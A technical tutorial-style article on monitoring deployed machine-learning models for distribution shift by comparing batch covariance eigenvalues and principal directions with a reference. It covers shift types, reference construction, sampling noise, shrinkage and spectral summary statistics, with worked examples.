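# Detecting distribution shift in deployed models from changes in covariance eigenvalues and eigenvectors

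## What is compared: data batches, covariance, eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it now receives. It is a common reason deployed models get worse, and it is easy to overlook because the correct answers that would reveal the errors are seldom available. In an online shop, the evidence that a prediction was wrong may be a returned parcel or a moderator's decision. According to *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), such signals come late or never.

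A deployed model's inputs are available immediately. One way to use them is to compute the covariance matrix of the training data once, then check whether each new batch varies in the same way. The matrix's eigenvectors give the directions in which the data vary, and its eigenvalues measure how much they vary along each. A shift can change either or both.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a fixed model trained on inputs from a distribution P. The operator holds a further sample from P as a reference. In production, the monitor takes the latest k unlabeled inputs from the model's input stream. These come from a distribution Q, and the task is to decide whether Q differs from P, preferably with a small k. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025)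 frames the same problem for medical systems as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that patient data have the same joint distribution before and after deployment, and an alarm means rejecting it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of an input X and its correct label Y factorises as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y). Distribution shift is usually classified by which of these factors has changed between training (subscript t) and deployment (subscript d), as in *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking datasets.

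- **Covariate shift:** $P_t(X) \neq P_d(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the case of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. The training recordings come from quiet hospital rooms. The public then coughs into a phone app, with background noise and with recordings that start halfway through the cough.
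- **Label shift:** $P_t(Y) \neq P_d(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. DataEval's case is an image classifier whose training set held targets and non-targets in equal numbers, and which then goes to work where targets are rare. It will report too many targets.
- **Concept drift:** $P_t(Y \mid X) \neq P_d(Y \mid X)$, while $P(X)$ stays the same. A city-centre flat may have lost much of its price after COVID-19 although nothing about the flat had changed, so a model that predicts prices from the flat's description is now wrong on the same inputs as before.

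Covariate shift has many ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, loose and vibrating sensor mountings, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain. Real events also combine different types of distribution shift.

A monitor that uses only inputs can detect a shift only if P(X) changes. P(X) changes by definition under covariate shift, and it normally changes under label shift too, because it is a mixture of the classes and their proportions have changed. Pure concept drift leaves P(X) unchanged, and Mougan Navarro concludes that detecting it requires labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* adds that tests for covariate shift rely on P(Y | X) staying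 constant, which is usually impossible to verify in practice. So even if a good input monitor raises no alarm, that is not evidence that the model's accuracy has held up.

### Judging a batch and judging a single input

A batch can be abnormal even if every input in it is ordinary. If a camera freezes on an unremarkable frame, each image looks normal on its own, but the images no longer vary. Conversely, a few bizarre inputs among thousands may barely change the batch's statistics. Scoring inputs one at a time is usually called out-of-distribution detection, and judging a whole batch is usually called drift detection or window-level detection. DataEval provides both, on the grounds that neither is sufficient alone. Applying a single-input score to every input in a batch does not always reveal drift, since Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the single-input scores that take little compute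 can fail to detect changes in the population.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried both approaches on aerial photographs. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on one collection and then ran it on photographs from another, using only the classes found in both. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They tested the detection methods on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally caught the shift more often, but one method was reliable at 16 images, while another detected little until the windows were larger.

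Six single-input scores separated old from new photographs only moderately, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a random shifted image scores as more anomalous than a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. The comparison with window tests is not quite equal, because a window test bases each decision on at least 16 images. The reported detection rate also counts only shifted windows, so it does not measure how often the same tests would raise false alarms.

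Covariance is computed from a batch of inputs, since a single input has no covariance. Detection is therefore delayed while the window fills. Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings because it depends on how fast data arrive in the application.

### From variance to principal directions

The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. Dividing the covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation.

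For n inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a column of d numbers, the mean and the covariance matrix are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top .$$

The diagonal of S holds the d variances, and the other entries hold the covariances. The reference covariance, $S_0$, is computed from data known to be normal, and the batch covariance, $S_1$, is computed from a new window of deployment data.

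Some faults are easy to see in the covariance matrix. For example, Hodge and colleagues mention a software error in which a module works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A change of one degree Celsius equals a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so the variance of that feature drops to 1/1.8², or about 31%, of its reference value.

Each batch is centered by subtracting its own mean. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) does this to separate changes in the mean from changes in covariance. A fault that adds the same constant to every reading changes the mean but not the covariance, so the mean needs a separate check. The paper measures the change in the mean as the distance between the two means divided by the square root of the total reference variance.

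The entries of S describe the data along the axes that somebody happened to measure, but data have a variance along every other direction as well. For a direction given by a vector u of length 1, the variance is $u^\top S u$. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which this number is largest, then for the largest among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has d of them. The solutions are the eigenvectors of S, the vectors that the matrix stretches without turning:

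$$S v = \lambda v .$$

The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along v. We call an eigenvector of a covariance matrix a principal direction, and the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest the spectrum. The data's coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the features. Roughly bell-shaped data can be pictured as an ellipsoid whose axes point along the principal directions, with lengths proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

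Eigendecomposition only reorganises the covariance matrix, but it makes the matrix easier to summarise. The privacy paper uses 768 features from a pretrained network. Their covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, too many to inspect, while the 768 sorted variances fit on one plot.

The small eigenvalues in that plot matter too. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) decomposed the covariance of image-model features in this way to study a single-input score that divides each squared deviation by the normal variance in its direction. For one of their models, most of the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images came from the directions of small variance.

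### Why one feature at a time is not enough

Testing each feature separately for a change in its distribution takes less computation, but Pullu and colleagues describe such tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". An example from DataEval is a sensor whose noise used to be independent across channels and is now correlated.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example. It compares 50,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, with both variances equal to 1 and no correlation, to 50,000 points from a distribution with the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that compares one feature at a time, gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so it detected no significant difference in either feature. More data would not have helped, because each feature taken alone has the same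 distribution in both samples.

The covariance matrix does differ. Its off-diagonal entry goes from 0 to 0.2, and its eigenvalues go from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.8, which means the round cloud has stretched along one diagonal and narrowed along the other. With 50,000 points, estimation noise would produce a far smaller change.

The change also matters to the model. In this experiment, the target was the product of the two features plus a little noise, so its average moved from 0 to 0.2. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) makes the general point that a model's predictions can drift even when no single feature has drifted.

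It is less clear how often real shifts change the relations between features without changing any single feature. Mougan and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 benchmark by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton in which many one-feature tests together did about as well as tests on all features jointly. Many real shifts presumably change both single features and the relations between them. The reason to use covariance is that it also covers shifts that change only the relations.

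### One reference and three batches

Two features are enough to show most of what can happen. Suppose the reference data has variance 4 along the first feature and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Its points form an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with the long axis along the first feature.

Batch A has the same orientation and proportions as the reference, but both variances are 1.5 times as large. Batch B is the reference turned by 90 degrees, so the ellipse is upright. Batch C is the reference turned by 30 degrees. On the original axes, its variances are 4 cos²30° + sin²30° = 3.25 and 4 sin²30° + cos²30° = 1.75, and the tilt creates a covariance of (4 − 1) sin 30° cos 30° ≈ 1.30.

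| | Variance of feature 1 | Variance of feature 2 | Covariance | Eigenvalues | First principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 and 1 | 0° |
| Batch A | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 and 1.5 | 0° |
| Batch B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 and 1 | 90° |
| Batch C | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 4 and 1 | 30° |

The total variance is 5 for the reference, 7.5 for A, and 5 for B and C, so it distinguishes only A from the reference. The sorted eigenvalues also distinguish only A, because rotating a cloud of points does not change them. The principal directions differ from the reference in B and C but not in A.

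Checking the variance of each feature separately would reveal a change in all three batches, but only because the features happen to lie along the principal directions of the reference. If we measure the same data on axes at 45 degrees to these, both features have variance 2.5 in both the reference and batch B. The two then differ only in the sign of the covariance, which is +1.5 in one and −1.5 in the other.

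One could also skip the decomposition and compare the matrices entry by entry. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* does so with

$$\frac{\lVert S_1 - S_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert S_0 \rVert_F},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and notes that this captures changes of orientation which a comparison of eigenvalues alone may miss. When the paper applied it to photographs with increasingly severe changes of brightness, the measure rose with the severity.

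In the small example, the measure is 0.50 for batch A, 1.03 for B and 0.51 for C. It detects all three changes, but gives nearly the same value for a cloud that has grown and one that has turned. An operator would want to know which happened, since growth might come from a noisier sensor and a turn from a changed relation between two features. Eigenvalues and eigenvectors distinguish the two cases.

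The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose the features, and estimate the reference covariance $S_0$ from data known to be normal.
2. Compute and store its eigenvalues and principal directions.
3. Collect a window of deployment inputs, extract the same features, and compute the batch covariance $S_1$ around the window's own mean.
4. Compare $S_1$ with $S_0$ in the size of the variation, in its directions, or in a ratio that combines the two.
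5. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold that normal batches rarely cross.
6. Find out what changed, and obtain some labels to see whether accuracy has suffered.

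## Building the reference: which features, how many samples, which estimate

The monitor compares every batch with the reference covariance, so a mistake in the reference affects every later result. Most mistakes come from choosing unsuitable features or data, or from using too few samples for the number of features.

### Raw inputs or internal features

For a table of a few dozen measurements, the raw inputs are usually good enough. The covariance matrix is small, and a change in it involves quantities the operator knows, such as temperature or age. Photographs are harder because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a covariance matrix with about 11 billion distinct entries. Pixel values also change with lighting and framing even if the subject stays the same. Monitors for images, sound and text therefore tend to use internal features, the numbers that a layer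 of the network computes from each input. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1,024 numbers that a detector of synthetic speech computes for each recording just before its final classification step.

Training makes internal features sensitive to information that helps with the task and less sensitive to everything else, so a change in other information may not show up in them. This is often welcome, since such a change is less likely to harm accuracy. Internal features are specific to one version of the model, so the operator has to recompute the reference after any retraining or change in preprocessing.

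The usual choice is the last layer before classification, but some evidence supports using earlier layers too. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) added intermediate layers to single-input detectors. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on inputs very unlike the training data and by over 7% on inputs close to it. Their criterion for choosing layers needs no examples of shifted data, which operators seldom have in advance. The best depth seems to depend on the data. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), early layers worked best on microscope images of tissue, where fine texture carries much of the information.

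*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the intermediate layers of an image model performs better on shifted data than one trained on the final layers. This is weaker evidence for monitoring the intermediate layers, because features that remain useful under a shift may not be the ones that reveal it.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) feeds covariance eigenvalues from a language model's hidden layers into a small classifier trained to detect fabricated answers and unfamiliar questions. The final layers were the most predictive on their own, but adding earlier layers made the results more stable across prompts and domains.

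None of these experiments compared a batch covariance with a stored reference, so they are only a starting point. A reasonable first attempt is to use the last layer before classification, one early layer and one middle layer, each with its own reference. Joining the layers into one long vector, as Ettori and colleagues do, multiplies the number of features and so the number of samples needed.

### Training data or held-out data

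Training data are plentiful and define what the network learned from, but its weights are fitted to those particular examples. Training a classifier tends to pull the features of each class together and push the classes apart, and this effect is partly specific to the training examples. New inputs from the same source can therefore scatter more widely around the class centers.

Suppose the variance along some direction is 1.0 on the training data and 1.2 on new, ordinary data. Every ordinary batch will then show a 20% increase. The operator must either accept false alarms or set a threshold so high that the monitor misses real changes of that size.

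Prokeš and colleagues built two references from training recordings, one for genuine speech and one for fake. They set each reference's cut-off so that 5% of its training recordings lay beyond it. The monitor raised an alert if a recording was far from both references or close to both. On evaluation recordings from the same benchmark as the training data, it raised alerts for 18% and 21% of recordings with two of the four detectors, and for 78% and 81% with the other two.

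Prokeš and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, whose evaluation recordings use different speakers and synthesis methods from the training recordings. Overfitted features could also be the cause, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the training data poorly represented the recordings the detectors would receive, even within the same benchmark.

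A safer reference is held-out normal data, meaning inputs from the same source that the network never trained on. One good source is an early period of deployment in which people checked the model's answers and found them sound. However, such a reference treats that period's conditions as normal, even where they already differed from the training data. Comparing the held-out covariance with the training covariance would reveal such differences. If held-out data are too scarce to estimate a whole covariance matrix, the operator can fit the matrix on training data and keep the held-out inputs for testing. Janiak and colleagues used ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, this way, fitting their covariances on its training images and using its validation images as the familiar test cases.

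The reference data should also be free of faulty readings. Variance is an average of squared deviations, so a single reading 20 standard deviations from the mean doubles the variance of a set of 400. *Covariance estimation*, a page in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, recommends a robust estimator if the data contain outliers. One such estimator, the Minimum Covariance Determinant, finds a given proportion of the observations that contains no outliers, computes their covariance, and rescales it to compensate for the selection. But it may also discard rare but legitimate inputs, which makes the reference too narrow.

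### Centering and scaling

Without centering, the diagonal of the matrix contains average squared values rather than variances. A feature with mean 10 and variance 1 would have a diagonal entry of 101, and the first principal direction would mostly point towards the mean. scikit-learn has a setting that skips centering on the assumption that the data already have mean zero, so it is worth checking whether it is on.

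The units of raw inputs affect the principal directions. Recording a length in millimeters instead of meters multiplies its variance by a million, which can be enough for that feature to determine the first principal direction. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference data and to use the same divisors for every batch. Computing new divisors for each batch would erase the changes in variance that the monitor is meant to detect. Batch A in the previous section, whose variances had both grown by half, would become identical to the reference.

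Another problem with internal features is that the length (norm) of the feature vector can vary greatly between inputs. When the mean is near zero, doubling all of an input's features roughly quadruples its contribution to the covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied how this variation affects the Mahalanobis distance, the variance-weighted single-input score that Janiak and colleagues also examined. If the features of each class followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all feature vectors in a class would have about the same length. In SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, the lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes.

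The score also worked badly on this model. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. The figure was 31.3% for a vision transformer whose lengths behaved roughly as expected, although the transformer was the less accurate classifier.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing means and covariances. This improved detection significantly and consistently across 44 image models. It also made the variances of the classes more alike. A measure of how far they deviate from the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the vision transformer, where it was already low.

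Dividing by length has a cost for a covariance monitor, because the length may itself carry the shift. Müller and Hein observed that images with little variation, such as a single flat color, often produce short feature vectors. A fogged lens might have a similar effect, and after normalization much of it could disappear. The operator should therefore track the mean and variance of the lengths separately. Janiak and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to replace each feature vector z by

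$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}} .$$

With β = 0 the features stay unchanged, and with β = 1 they are all scaled to length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 9 are scaled to lengths 2 and 3, which reduces the difference between them. The best β varied widely between models and datasets, but it can be chosen using only familiar data.

### How far eigenvalues spread by chance

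Even with suitable features and clean data, the eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix differ from the true ones in a systematic way: the largest come out too large and the smallest too small. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the effect for the simplest case, in which d independent features all have variance 1. Let c = d/n be the number of features per sample. As both numbers grow with c fixed at 1 or less, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread out with density

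$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi c x}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{c})^2, \quad b = (1+\sqrt{c})^2,$$

between a and b. In this form the law appears in Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*.

With 100 features and 400 samples, c = 0.25 and √c = 0.5, so the sample eigenvalues run from 0.5² = 0.25 to 1.5² = 2.25, although every true eigenvalue is 1. An operator who expected values near 1 would see one direction with more than twice the normal variance and another with a quarter of it, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

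With 400 samples, the estimated variance of any one of these features would typically be off by only about 0.07. The largest eigenvalue is biased upward because the first principal direction is the one along which these particular samples spread most, and in 100 dimensions there are a great many directions to choose from. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, prove that no other set of perpendicular axes gives variances as widely dispersed as the eigenvalues. The average of the eigenvalues has no such bias, so the estimate of total variance remains good.

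Accuracy therefore depends on the number of samples per feature. Ledoit and Wolf remark that 200 observations are "not nearly enough" for 100 variables, and compare this to estimating a single variance from two observations. In the equal-variance case, keeping the largest estimated eigenvalue within 10% of its true value takes about 420 samples per feature. For a network with 768 features, that is more than 320,000 samples, which a reference set may reach but a batch seldom will.

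The simple formula assumes that all features have the same true variance and that the samples are independent. Real features usually violate the first assumption. The operator can instead estimate the noise by drawing many batches of the intended size from a Gaussian distribution with the reference covariance and computing each batch's eigenvalues. Drawing the batches from held-out data from normal operation is better, because it does not assume a Gaussian distribution.

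Dependence between samples is easier to overlook. Neighboring video frames, for example, are nearly identical. If 400 frames carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the noise will be roughly that of c = 1, where the eigenvalues spread from 0 to 4. Ettori and colleagues use the Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline for windows of successive tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). These tokens also depend on one another, so deviations from the law may partly reflect that dependence.

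### How large a change must be to show

Suppose now that one direction has truly gained variance and the other 99 have not. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when the largest sample eigenvalue reveals this. If the true variance along the direction is ℓ and all the others are 1, then for large matrices

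$$\lambda_1 \to \begin{cases} (1+\sqrt{c})^2 & \text{if } \ell \le 1+\sqrt{c}, \\[4pt] \ell + \dfrac{c\,\ell}{\ell-1} & \text{if } \ell > 1+\sqrt{c}. \end{cases}$$

With 100 features and 400 samples, the threshold is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the variance along one direction rises to 1.4, the largest eigenvalue stays at about 2.25, the same as with no change. If the variance doubles to 2, the largest eigenvalue rises to 2 + 0.25 × 2 / 1 = 2.5 and separates from the rest, though it still overestimates the true variance. At or below the threshold, the batch's first principal direction doesn't show which direction changed, because for large matrices the two are perpendicular (*Sparse PCA*, 2024).

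Baik and colleagues proved the result for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Baik and Silverstein proved it for real data, Gaussian or not, and found a matching threshold for lost variance. When there are more samples than features, a direction's eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the spectrum once its true variance is below 1 − √c, which is 0.5 in the example. With fewer samples than features, a loss of variance in one direction has no visible effect on the eigenvalues.

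These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they are fairly accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein generated 200 samples of 100 features and gave three directions true variances of 0.1, 3 and 4. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 0.04, 3.75 and 4.67. They observed 0.04, 3.55 and 4.66 with Gaussian data, and 0.05, 3.62 and 4.71 with variables that were always −1 or 1.

For 100 features, the formulas give the following:

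| Samples | Eigenvalues if nothing has changed | Variance must rise above | Or fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The second and third columns are easy to confuse. *EigenTrack* mixes them up when it requires the true variance to exceed (1 + √c)², which is 2.25 in the example. That threshold applies to the sample eigenvalue, which passes it when the true variance is above 1.5.

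The threshold limits which changes the largest eigenvalue can reveal, and other statistics may detect smaller ones. For a direction chosen before seeing the batch, the variance estimated from 400 samples has a standard error of about 7%, so a rise to 1.4 would be easy to detect.

### More features than samples

After centering, n samples vary along at most n − 1 directions, so the covariance matrix of a window of 64 images with 768 features has at least 705 zero eigenvalues. These zeros result from the small window and are not evidence that the images have stopped varying in those directions. A covariance matrix with zero eigenvalues is singular, so it has no inverse, and any method that divides by its eigenvalues fails. With slightly more samples than features, the inverse exists, but the smallest eigenvalues are still far too small, and dividing by them greatly magnifies noise.

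A singular covariance is a bigger problem in the reference than in the batch, because most ratio methods divide by the reference variances. With a large, well-estimated reference, a monitor can still compute some useful measures from a singular batch covariance.

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance by a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix. In the version by Ledoit and Wolf, the simpler matrix gives every direction the same variance:

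$$S^{*} = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m\, I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d},$$

where m is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm. With α = 0.5, the range from 0.25 to 2.25 in the earlier example narrows to 0.625 to 1.625. For any α above 0 there are no zero eigenvalues left (unless the data do not vary at all), so the matrix has an inverse.

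The best weight on the simpler matrix is the expected squared error of S divided by the expected squared distance between S and that matrix. If half of 100 Gaussian features have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the true eigenvalues have a mean squared deviation of 0.25 from their average. With 400 samples, estimation error adds roughly d/n = 0.25 per feature, so the weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With 10,000 samples, the error is 0.01 and the weight falls to about 0.04.

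Nobody knows the true covariance, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate both quantities from the data. The spread of the sample eigenvalues gives the distance. For the error, they treat S as the average of n matrices, one from each input, and measure how much these matrices differ from S. scikit-learn includes this method and a variant that aims for a smaller error if the data are Gaussian.

Prokeş and colleagues shrank their references with a fixed weight of 0.9, which had given the most stable results in preliminary experiments. AASIST, one of their two detector designs, produced features that varied in only a few directions. Without shrinkage, the AASIST version trained on the newer benchmark raised an alert for every recording in the older one. With shrinkage, it still did so for 99.7% of them. For the version trained on the older benchmark, shrinkage cut alerts on that same benchmark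 from 28.1% to 17.9%. With the other design, MHFA, the corresponding figure rose from 9.4% to 21.0%. Because shrinkage can raise the number of alerts as well as lower it, the operator has to test it on normal data from the application.

If the reference and the batch each get their own best shrinkage weight, a reference of 10,000 samples might get 0.04 and a batch of 400 might get 0.5, as in the calculation above. Their eigenvalues would then differ even if the data had not changed. Shrinking the batch also hides real changes. With a weight of 0.9 and many features of variance 1, if the variance in one direction tripled, its estimate would rise only from 1 to about 1.2. It is usually better to shrink only the reference, and only as far as needed for stable division.

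Shrinkage also doesn't improve the estimated principal directions, because the common methods change only the eigenvalues and leave the eigenvectors alone, as Koman (2026) notes in *Error Propagation in Spectral Functionals of Shrinkage Covariance Estimators*. Koman also shows that, with many features, shrinkage can bias the estimated share of variance along the top directions. Ledoit and Wolf, in *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, present a more flexible formula that outperforms the linear one but also keeps the sample eigenvectors.

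Another remedy is to reduce the number of features. Projecting everything onto 20 principal directions of the reference lowers c from 0.25 to 0.05 for a batch of 400, and in the equal-variance case noise then spreads the eigenvalues only from 0.60 to 1.50. But the monitor can no longer detect changes outside those 20 directions. When Janiak and colleagues repeated their detection tests with only part of the spectrum, a few top directions were enough for some image models, while others needed most of the spectrum.

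Larger batches avoid these compromises but take longer to fill. The noise depends on the square root of c, so halving the smallest detectable rise takes four times as many samples.

### Signs of a bad reference

Before relying on a reference, the operator should compare it with a few dozen held-out normal batches of the size planned for deployment. The following symptoms indicate particular mistakes.

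| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Normal batches nearly all vary more than the reference | The reference comes from training data, or cleaning removed legitimate inputs | Rebuild it from held-out data |
| Many reference eigenvalues are zero or almost zero | Too few samples, or constant and duplicate features | Remove such features, add samples, or shrink |
| The first principal direction is almost a single feature | Features in different units | Divide by the reference standard deviations |
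| The first principal direction points towards the mean | Missing centering | Subtract the mean and recompute |
| Removing a handful of inputs changes the largest eigenvalue a lot | Outliers | Inspect those inputs, or use a robust estimator |
| Two random halves of the reference have clearly different eigenvalues | Too few independent samples | Collect more, spaced further apart in time |
| Random halves agree, but the earlier and later halves differ | The data shifted while the reference was being collected | Choose a stable period, or keep separate references |

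## Comparing eigenvalues: ratios and summaries of the spectrum

The simplest comparison sorts the eigenvalues of the reference and of the batch from largest to smallest, and computes the relative change at each position. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, another version of their study of image-model features, define the relative eigenvalue shift as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\lambda_i(S_1) - \lambda_i(S_0)}{\lambda_i(S_0)} .$$

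Batch A from the first section has eigenvalues 6 and 1.5, and the reference has 4 and 1. The shifts are (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5 and (1.5 − 1)/1 = 0.5, or +50% each. For batches B and C, which are rotations of the reference, both shifts are zero.

The index i is an eigenvalue's rank by size. The first batch eigenvalue is therefore the variance along the direction in which the batch varies most, which may not be the direction in which the reference varies most. Janiak and colleagues describe a positive shift as the features spreading out along the corresponding eigenvector, but this is correct only if the principal directions have kept both their orientation and their order.

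Suppose the variance along the first reference direction falls from 4 to 1, while the variance along the second rises from 1 to 5. The sorted batch eigenvalues are 5 and 1, so the shifts are +25% and zero. An operator might misread this as a 25% gain along the first direction, which actually lost three quarters of its variance, and miss the fivefold increase along the second. An eigenvalue shift clearly larger than the noise shows that the covariance has changed, but identifying which directions changed requires the eigenvectors.

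Halving a variance gives a shift of −50% and doubling it gives +100%, so an average over many positions is biased towards increases. The logarithm of the ratio, log(λᵢ(S₁)/λᵢ(S₀)), is −0.69 and +0.69 for the same two changes.

It also gives tiny eigenvalues the same weight as large ones. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as +200%, the same as a rise from 4 to 12. This helps if the evidence of a shift lies in directions of small variance, as it did for some of the image models, but not if the small eigenvalues are mostly estimation noise, which then distorts the comparison.

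### Matching the sample size

In the earlier example of 100 equal-variance features and 400 samples, chance alone spread the eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25. Compared with a very large reference sample, whose eigenvalues are all close to 1, that batch's eigenvalues would differ by −75% to +125% even though the distribution had not changed.

Replacing the reference eigenvalues with a baseline that has the same bias brings the shifts for unchanged batches near zero. This baseline is computed by sorting the eigenvalues of each of many held-out normal batches of 400, then averaging them position by position.

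However, the shifts no longer measure changes in the true variance. By the formula in the previous section, doubling the variance along one direction raises the largest eigenvalue to about 2.5, which is only 11% above the baseline of 2.25. This increase is still usually detectable, because the largest eigenvalue of normal batches has a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

### Summaries in one number

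A network with 768 features produces 768 eigenvalue shifts per batch, so many monitors reduce the spectrum to a few numbers. The table below gives the common ones, where T is the sum of the eigenvalues and pᵢ = λᵢ/T is the share of variance at position i. The example reference has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. In one batch every eigenvalue grows by half, in another only the largest doubles, and in the third only the smallest falls to a tenth of its reference value.

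| Summary | Formula | Reference | All × 1.5 | Largest × 2 | Smallest ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | $T$ | 16 | 24 | 24 | 15.1 |
| Share of the largest | $\lambda_1 / T$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Share of the top K (here 2) | $\sum_{i \le K} \lambda_i / T$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Trace-to-top ratio | $T / \lambda_1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Participation ratio | $T^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$ | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.07 | 2.68 |
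| Spectral entropy | $-\sum p_i \log p_i$ | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Condition number | $\lambda_1 / \lambda_d$ | 8 | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Slope of the log spectrum | slope of the line fitted to $\log \lambda_i$ against $i$ | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.69 | −1.02 |

Total variance is 24 in both of the first two batches, so it cannot distinguish growth in every direction from growth in one. The trace-to-top ratio is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue's share, so tracking both adds no information. The share of the top K eigenvalues is also called the absorption ratio. Koman describes its use in finance, where a rise suggests that many assets have begun to move together. This ratio stays the same when variance shifts only among the top K eigenvalues or only among the rest. For example, if the top two eigenvalues changed from 8 and 4 to 6 and 6, their share would stay at 0.75.

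The participation ratio is a soft count of the directions in use. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly n. Lowering one of the n a little gives a value between n − 1 and n, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* explains. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives another way to understand it. If the eigenvalues have mean μ and variance s², then

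$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d}{1 + s^2/\mu^2},$$

where d counts the nonzero eigenvalues. The ratio is largest when all of them are equal, and falls as they become more uneven.

Spectral entropy also rises as the variance spreads more evenly, and its exponential is again a count of directions. According to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024), this count is never smaller than the participation ratio, and the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Entropy is more sensitive to small eigenvalues, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also points out, so the count can be much larger than the participation ratio when many small eigenvalues together hold much of the variance.

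For example, suppose one direction holds half of the variance and 500 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 3.99 and the exponential of the entropy is 44.7. If only 250 directions then share that second half of the variance, the participation ratio barely changes, to 3.98, while the exponential of the entropy drops to 31.6. A monitor that uses only the participation ratio would miss the loss of half of the smaller directions.

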